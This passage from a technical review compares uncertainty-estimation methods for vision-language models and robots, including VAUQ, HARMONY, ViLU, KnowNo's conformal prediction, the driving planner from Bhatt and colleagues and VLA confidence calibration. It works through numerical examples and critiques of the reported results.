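Seifi and colleagues turn these results into a rule that uses token entropy at a temperature of 1 for answers of at most five words and P(true) for longer ones. To make the two scores comparable, the rule converts them into error probabilities using up to 60 labeled answers from each benchmark.

The rule matches KLE's AUROC of 0.74 but needs only 2 runs instead of 11. An additional run can be used to prompt the model to return "unknown" if it can't answer confidently. If the model returns "unknown", the original answer moves to the top of the uncertainty ranking. This raises the rule's AUROC to 0.79.

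With or without the abstention check, the system can answer 0.48 of the questions with at most 20% errors. Presumably most of the answers the check flags were already too uncertain to pass at that limit. The comparison applies the check only to versions of the rule, and KLE might well benefit from it too.

The rule may fit these benchmarks too closely, because Seifi and colleagues chose the scores after seeing which ones did well on the same questions. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, so its calibration and test questions seem to be identical. But they also tried other scores for longer answers, and most performed similarly, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice. A test on new benchmarks would be more convincing.

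### Measuring how much the image matters

None of these scores measures whether an answer depends on the image. A model that answers "tennis" to every sports question may have low token entropy and also rate its answer as true. *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how much the image reduces the model's uncertainty.

Let $H(y \mid v, t)$ be the average token entropy for answer $y$, given image $v$ and question $t$. The method then removes the parts of the image that received the most attention while the model wrote the answer, and computes the entropy again with the remaining parts, $v_{\text{masked}}$. The difference is the image-information score:

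$$\mathrm{IS} = H(y \mid v_{\text{masked}}, t) - H(y \mid v, t)$$

The uncertainty score subtracts a multiple of it from the original entropy:

$$u = H(y \mid v, t) - \alpha\,\mathrm{IS}$$

Suppose the model answers "red" to a question about a bus and "tennis" to one about a blurred photograph, both with an entropy of 0.2. Masking the bus raises the entropy to 1.4, but masking the blurred figures raises it only to 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores are −0.40 for "red" and 0.15 for "tennis", so they distinguish two answers that entropy alone could not.

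Unlike the prior in FUSE, this measure depends on the image and question together. It would underrate correct answers that don't depend on the image, such as that a banana is yellow. It also misses errors where the model uses the image but misinterprets it. Masking the Junkers aircraft would probably make the model less certain of "1940", so the wrong date would look well supported.

Park and colleagues tested the method on ViLP, which asks the same question about an image that fits common expectations and one that contradicts them. With the smaller LLaVA-1.5, EigenScore's performance fell by 26% on the contradictory images. The table gives AUROCs for the whole dataset.

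| Model | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty | VAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion weights | 0.637 | 0.556 | 0.770 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion weights | 0.635 | 0.586 | 0.695 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.520 | 0.579 | 0.641 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.642 | 0.674 | 0.652 |

The gain is largest on the oldest model and disappears on InternVL3.5, where VL-Uncertainty did better. On three further datasets, VAUQ had the highest AUROC in eleven of twelve cases, but its lead was sometimes only 0.001. Some of the results for competing methods also look low. Park and colleagues report 0.601 for semantic entropy with Qwen2.5-VL on MM-Vet, while Huy and colleagues obtained 0.716 with the same model family and dataset. Park and colleagues didn't test UMPIRE or FUSE.

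### Learning from labeled answers

Developers who have enough answers labeled correct or incorrect can train a predictor instead of designing a formula. *HARMONY* (Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) trains a small transformer with 113 million weights to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Its inputs are the question, the answer, the probability of each answer token, and the VLM's internal vectors for the question and answer tokens. These vectors come from a layer that has already processed the image, so they may contain evidence of a mismatch between the image and the answer.

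The table gives AUROCs for LLaVA with 13 billion weights. It includes two earlier predictors: MSF, which uses internal vectors, and LARS, which uses token probabilities. Mushtaq and colleagues trained all three predictors separately for each dataset.

| Score | Trained on labels | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized confidence | No | 0.775 | 0.756 | 0.824 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.808 | 0.709 | 0.642 |
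| MSF | Yes | 0.776 | 0.864 | 0.965 |
| LARS | Yes | 0.815 | 0.853 | 0.969 |
| HARMONY | Yes | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.973 |

Training helped most on VizWiz, where many questions can't be answered from the photograph, and on the medical images of PathVQA. An AUROC of 0.97 is so high that the predictors may have learned which kinds of questions LLaVA gets wrong. That is a legitimate way to predict errors, and it can catch wrong answers that LLaVA repeats every time, but it works only if new questions resemble the training questions.

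Mushtaq and colleagues' comparison of inputs is good evidence for combining signals. On A-OKVQA, the network had an AUROC of 0.595 with the text alone, 0.802 with text and token probabilities, and 0.807 with text and internal vectors. With all three, it reached 0.837, so the token probabilities and internal vectors each contain some information that the other lacks.

Mushtaq and colleagues trained the predictor on A-OKVQA, then tested it on data with a growing share of questions from OK-VQA. AUROC fell steadily for every trained predictor. It also fell for length-normalized confidence, which isn't trained, so part of the decline must come from the questions. HARMONY stayed ahead of the others, but this is a mild test because the questions in both datasets require outside knowledge. In a shorter workshop version of the work, they trained the predictor directly on OK-VQA, and its AUROC there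 was 0.796, still lower than on A-OKVQA.

### Predicting the errors of CLIP

*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar predictor for models like CLIP, which choose the best description of an image from a list instead of writing an answer. A small network receives three vectors: the image's embedding, the embedding of the chosen description, and a weighted average of the embeddings of all candidate descriptions. The weights depend on the image, so the average can reveal whether a second description would fit almost as well.

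On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, ViLU had an AUROC of 0.895. The simplest alternative, one minus the probability of the chosen description, scored 0.808, and BayesVLM scored 0.815. A network that received only the image's embedding scored 0.787, and adding the chosen description's embedding raised this to 0.888. Most of the information about errors is therefore in the relationship between the image and the text.

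Lafon and colleagues describe ViLU as well calibrated because its scores cluster near 0 and 1, but this shows discrimination rather than calibration. Their training method actually works against calibration. It multiplies the loss on wrong predictions by

$$w = \log\left(1 + \frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{\text{number of wrong predictions}}\right)$$

If CLIP errs on 10% of images, $w$ is 2.3. For an image with true error probability $q$, the score that minimizes the weighted loss is $wq/(wq + 1 - q)$. With $q = 0.1$, this score is 0.20, twice the true value.

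Most of ViLU's advantage disappears on new datasets. When Lafon and colleagues trained it separately for each of 13 datasets, its false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% was on average about 41 percentage points lower than that of the simple probability score. When they trained it once on a large collection of captioned images and applied it unchanged to twelve of these datasets, its average rate was 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for the simple score. According to their figures, ViLU did worse than the simple score on four of the twelve, although they write that it did better on all of them. On photographs of cars, its rate was 84.1%, compared with 73.4% for the simple score.

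The predictor that used only the image did much worse after the same transfer, with an average rate of 89.1%. This suggests that any method that predicts errors from the image alone may transfer poorly.

### How many labels each method needs

FUSE uses far fewer labels than the trained predictors, because fitting its prior as the appendix describes requires no graded answers.

| Method | What the labels determine | Labels |
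|---|---|---|
| FUSE | Threshold and one constant | 500 |
| Choice by answer length | Thresholds and conversion to probabilities | Up to 60 per benchmark |
| HARMONY | 113 million weights | About 2,000 to match length-normalized confidence, 6,000 to beat other trained predictors |
| ViLU on ImageNet | Weights of a small network | 2.5% of the training images, or roughly 30,000, to beat the simple probability score |

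The numbers come from different tasks, so they indicate only the scale. HARMONY's requirement also applies to each VLM separately, because models differ in their internal vectors and in the mistakes they make. A developer with 500 graded answers would probably do better with length-normalized confidence than with HARMONY.

FUSE uses few labels, but because correctness labels don't influence its prior, it can't learn that a model is unreliable on, say, calorie counts, where the sampled answers may all agree. Its logistic variant has the same limitation because it only rescales the finished posterior.

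As a compromise, a logistic regression could take a few existing scores, such as token entropy, P(true) and semantic volume, and learn from graded answers how much weight to give each. With these three inputs it would have only four constants to fit, so a few hundred labels should be enough. A score that added nothing would get a weight close to zero.

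## Robots that ask, look again or stop

A robot that is unsure can decline to answer, ask a person, move its camera or hand over the task. Zhang and Carlone name robotics as a motive for FUSE, but they report only question-answering experiments and leave robotic 3D scene understanding to future work. Other researchers have built systems that act on their uncertainty, and most keep a set of possible actions or several separate scores instead of one fused number.

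### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, in which a language model plans a robot's next step and asks for help when several steps seem plausible. This could happen if the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

1. The language model receives a text description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
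2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right. The probabilities of the five letters serve as its confidences. Because each answer is a single letter, long descriptions are not at a disadvantage.
3. A method called conformal prediction keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

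Conformal prediction sets the threshold using $N$ examples with known answers. If $f_i$ is the confidence the model gave to the correct option in example $i$, the example's nonconformity score is $1 - f_i$. To keep the correct option with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, let $\hat{q}$ be the score in position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

when the scores are in ascending order, and keep every option with a confidence of at least $1-\hat{q}$.

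Suppose nine examples have the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and the target is 80%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so $\hat{q}$ is the eighth score, 0.70, and the threshold is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

| Instruction | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Other options together | Options kept | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Place the bowl in the microwave" | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Both bowls | Asks |
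| "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Plastic bowl | Acts |

The method works because a new example's score is equally likely to fall into any of the ten positions among the nine old scores. In 80% of cases it falls into one of the lowest eight, and the set then contains the correct option. The confidences don't need to be accurate, but new situations must come from the same distribution as the examples.

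The 80% is an average over all the calibration sets one might have collected. Ren and colleagues use a stricter guarantee that holds for 99% of such sets. With their 400 examples, they have to calibrate for about 89% to meet a target of 85%.

The robot can still make confident errors. In the example with a score of 0.90, the correct option had a confidence of 0.10. If a wrong action had the remaining 0.90 of the confidence, the robot would carry it out without asking. Conformal prediction limits how often this happens but can't identify the individual cases.

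### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. A robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a simulated person's preferences, which the planner knew only in part. A mobile robot in an office kitchen moved or threw away objects after ambiguous instructions. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a fixed level. Ren and colleagues chose that level so that both methods would plan equally well.

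| Robot | Method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simple Set | – | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never asks | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen robot | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

A robot that always asks for help would meet any success target, so how often it asks matters as much as how often it succeeds. KnowNo asked less often than Simple Set, but the sorting arm still needed help at least once in 92% of its trials.

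The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, although 87% of its plans were correct. The guarantee covers the plans and assumes that the text describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out every step it chooses, and that the person answers faithfully.

When Ren and colleagues replaced the planner, Google's PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, 87% of the plans were still correct, but the robot asked for help more often, in 86% of cases. GPT-3.5 was biased toward options D and E regardless of their content. As the theory predicts, its less reliable confidence scores led to more questions instead of more errors.

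They also tried giving the model 20 differently worded prompts per decision and using the share of prompts for which it chose an option as that option's confidence. In some scenarios the model never chose the correct option, so that option had a confidence of zero and asking the person to choose among the other options couldn't help. Disagreement scores have the same weakness when a model repeats a wrong answer.

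### Errors over many steps

If a task has ten steps and each has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

To succeed at 95% of such tasks, the robot could make an error on only about 0.5% of steps. Real errors aren't independent, so with the same 5% error rate per step, the share of tasks that fail could be anywhere from 5%, if the errors all occur in the same tasks, to 50%, if no task has more than one error.

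KnowNo avoids the independence assumption by calibrating on whole tasks. It scores each task by the lowest confidence the model gave to the correct option at any step. A threshold that keeps 95% of the tasks therefore keeps the correct option at every step of those tasks. This threshold is lower than one calibrated on single steps, so the sets of options are larger and the robot asks for help more often.

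FUSE's threshold applies to single questions. At its limit of 20% errors, ten independent answers would all be correct only 11% of the time.

### Separating perception from planning

KnowNo assumes the description of the scene is correct. In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) compute one score for what the robot sees and another for what it plans to do. They call both uncertainty scores, although higher values mean more certainty.

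They used the smaller LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion weights, to plan driving maneuvers. For the perception score, a small network on top of the CLIP encoder assigns each object confidences for classes such as "car" and "pedestrian". If $c_2$ is the second-highest confidence and $F(x)$ is the share of nonconformity scores below $x$ in a calibration set, then

$$u_p = F(1 - c_2)$$

If $u_p$ is below 0.7, the robot turns the camera, switches to another one or takes a new picture after a short delay.

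For the decision score, the VLM writes a plan and is then asked whether the plan follows the traffic rules. The probability it assigns to "yes" is the confidence, much as in P(true). To calibrate this confidence, Bhatt and colleagues translated 400 plans into a formal representation and used a program called a model checker to test them against ten rules, such as always waiting for pedestrians. Checking plans in advance is useful because a formal check can be slow, while looking up a calibrated score is almost instant. The robot carries out a plan only if its decision score is at least 0.7.

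For an individual image, $u_p$ can exceed the chance of recognizing the objects correctly, although Bhatt and colleagues interpret it as a lower bound on that chance. Suppose a two-class classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on half of all images and is always right about them. On the other half, it has a confidence of 0.6 and is right half the time. An image from the second half has $c_2 = 0.4$. Three quarters of the calibration scores are below 0.6, so $u_p$ is 0.75 for that image, but the chance of being right is 0.5. Conformal guarantees hold on average over images for a target fixed in advance, whereas this formula sets a different target for each image.

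The decision score has a similar problem because its calibration leaves out plans that fail the check. A plan would get the same score whether one plan in ten failed the check or nine in ten did. Both scores can still be useful for ranking, but their values are not guaranteed probabilities.

### The driving results

Bhatt and colleagues tested the system on 50 real driving scenes. They also fine-tuned LLaVA on plans that had passed the model checker, either with all the images or without those that had a low perception score. The table gives the average scores and the average probability that a plan followed the rules.

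| Model | Perception score | Decision score | Plan follows the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one look | 0.842 | 0.279 | not reported |
| Original, looks again | 0.936 | 0.306 | 0.316 |
| Fine-tuned on all images, looks again | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
| Fine-tuned on clear images, looks again | 0.936 | 0.955 | 0.959 |

These results are good evidence for keeping the perception and decision scores separate. Looking again improved perception but barely changed the decision score, because a better picture doesn't contain the traffic rules, which the model learned through fine-tuning. Choosing the training images by perception score added only 0.026 to the last column, so most of the improvement came from training on checked plans.

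After fine-tuning, four of the 50 plans still broke a rule. All four had decision scores below 0.7, so the threshold reduced violations from 8% to zero. Even if the robot carried out all 46 remaining plans without a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as about 6%. Bhatt and colleagues don't say how many good plans the threshold also blocked.

Stricter thresholds slow the robot down. In simulation, raising both thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the probability of following the rules from 0.857 to 0.981, but it also increased the average number of additional looks from 0.3 to 3.6. These averages are all multiples of 1/17, which suggests that the test had only 17 scenes.

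### Confidence in a movement

Unlike KnowNo and the driving system, which plan in words, a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) studied four VLAs and two compressed versions of one of them. They tested the models on simulated robots, using sets of household tasks with 500 trials per set.

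One of the models, OpenVLA, produces one token for each of seven parts of a movement, such as rotating the wrist or closing the gripper. Zollo and Zemel use the average probability of the chosen tokens as the confidence that the whole task will succeed:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} \max_k p_{t,k}^{(d)}$$

Here $p_{t,k}^{(d)}$ is the probability of token $k$ for part $d$ at time $t$. The calculation needs no additional samples, but it measures certainty about the next movement, not the chance of completing the task.

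OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through the task, then leveled off or became worse again. A robot that has irreversibly knocked over a bottle may still assign high confidence to its next movement. Averaging all the confidences so far separated successes from failures better, which improved the Brier score. But the averages for failed trials were far too high, which generally worsened the expected calibration error (ECE).

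Zollo and Zemel suggest stopping a robot only if its confidence is low and it is close to an object. In one trial with a wine bottle, confidence fell sharply before the gripper reached the bottle, and the robot later knocked it over. In another, confidence started low but recovered, and the robot succeeded, so it would have been wrong to stop it immediately. The rule would have interrupted at least one successful trial. These are selected examples. The study also measured progress as a percentage of the finished trial, which a robot in use would have to estimate.

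Two simple corrections improved calibration before the first movement:

- **Rephrased instructions.** The model computes its confidence for 20 wordings of the instruction, and the system averages them. The robot still follows the original wording. ECE fell in five of six tests, by up to roughly 40%.
- **Separate scaling for each part of the movement.** ECE differed by up to a factor of two between parts. Fitting a separate Platt curve to each reduced ECE by almost 20% in some cases, compared with fitting one curve to the average.

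Both corrections concern calibration, so they don't show that the confidence is better at identifying failures. Zollo and Zemel also describe two dedicated failure detectors from 2025. SAFE, by Gu and colleagues, uses a VLA's internal vectors and is designed to work across tasks. A detector by Xu and colleagues is designed to recognize failures after training only on successful runs.

### Asking or getting help with the movement

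A low confidence can mean that the instruction is unclear or that the robot can't do the task. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, distinguish these cases by extending KnowNo's approach to movements:

1. The robot's control model proposes several movements.
2. A second model, called a world model, predicts what the camera would show after each one.
3. A VLM describes the predicted outcomes in words and chooses the one that fits the instruction. It can also choose "none of the above".
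4. Conformal prediction turns the VLM's confidences into a set of options.

If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to demonstrate the movement and learns from the correction.

The calibration uses the lowest confidence that the VLM gave to any acceptable option. If two cups both fit the instruction and have confidences of 0.6 and 0.3, the nonconformity score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The resulting sets tend to include both cups, so the robot asks which one the user wants instead of guessing.

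Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over methods without calibration. Their rule is less clear when the set contains one movement and "none of the above". The robot would then ask what the person wants, although the doubt is whether the movement would work. A mistaken prediction by the world model could also make a bad movement look suitable.

### "Bring the cup"

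A robot told to "bring the cup" can be uncertain for three reasons: two cups may be in plain view, a box may hide part of the tabletop, or the only cup may be a folding one that the robot doesn't recognize. The table uses invented scores and the weights from the earlier toy version of FUSE, 0.2 for the input and 0.8 for the sampled answers.

| Cause | Score from the input | Score from the answers | Fused score | Remedy |
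|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cups | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Ask which one |
| Blocked view | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Move the camera |
| Unknown object | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Defer to a person |

With a threshold of 0.5, the robot would correctly hesitate every time. But the fused score is the same in all three rows, so the robot can't use it to choose what to do next. Moving the camera won't reveal which of two visible cups the person wants, and asking "Which cup?" won't help a robot that can't recognize the only cup. A fused score may be enough if the robot can only act or stop, but a robot with several remedies needs the information that fusing discards. Wang and colleagues make the same point about VLMs in general, where the remedies are to retake the picture, rephrase the question or defer.

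A robot that kept the two signals separate would identify the blocked view in this table. It would be less reliable at distinguishing the other two causes, since their scores are similar. Two cups are ambiguous only given the instruction, and FUSE's prior can't reflect that. An unfamiliar cup might also raise the prior as much as a blocked view does.

The options themselves are more informative. "Red cup" and "blue cup" suggest a question to the person, while "none of the above" suggests that the robot needs help. None of the three systems covers all three causes on its own:

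| Cause | KnowNo | Bhatt and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cups | Asks which one | No remedy, unless a rule covers the choice | Asks which one |
| Blocked view | Assumes the scene description is complete | Looks again | No camera movement |
| Unknown object | Can ask, if the description includes the object | Looks again, perhaps without end | Asks for a demonstration |

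A robot could combine these remedies by looking again first, since that is usually easier than getting a person's help. If the perception score rises, the view was probably the problem. If it stays low after two or three looks, the object is probably unfamiliar and the robot should defer. If the robot sees clearly but several options remain, it should ask. The result of one remedy helps the robot choose the next, which a single score for a fixed picture can't do.

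The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" would be a poor guide to whether a robot should ask, look again or stop. Uncertainty from a blocked view counts as aleatoric in a fixed photograph, but a robot can remove it by moving its camera.

### The time that sampling takes

FUSE samples 50 answers per question. If each took 0.2 seconds and they were generated one after another, the robot would wait 10 seconds. A car at 36 kilometers per hour covers 100 meters in that time. Generating the answers in parallel is faster but takes more memory. The prior adds to the wait if FUSE searches for latent points as GroVE does.

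Taking fewer samples would help. UMPIRE ranked errors almost as well with five answers, and Zhang and Carlone report that FUSE also works well with far fewer than 50. But for a VLA, one sample may be an entire sequence of movements, and Zollo and Zemel point out that a robot may be unable to try several of these in the physical world. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by predicting the outcomes with a world model, so the result depends on that model.

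A robot could also sample several answers only when it has time to compare them. Token probabilities are available as soon as the model has chosen a movement, so the robot can use them for a quick check at every step. It could make the slower comparison before picking up something fragile.

### New surroundings

A threshold calibrated in one place may fail in another. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.30 kept the correct option 80% of the time. If the correct option reaches 0.30 in only 60% of situations in a new kitchen, the robot will leave it out 40% of the time, and the user could not detect this from the calculation.

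Bhatt and colleagues calibrated their scores in a driving simulator and used them on real roads. To justify this, they compared the classifier's confidences on simulated and real images and found similar distributions. But they included only objects that the classifier had recognized correctly, so the comparison could look the same even if the classifier made twice as many errors on real images. A better check would measure how often the classifier is wrong at each level of confidence in both settings.

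Ren and colleagues suggest collecting calibration examples where the robot will work, such as in the user's home. Labeling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. That is feasible for one kitchen. But if the household's objects or requests changed enough, the guarantee would no longer hold, and someone would have to label new examples.
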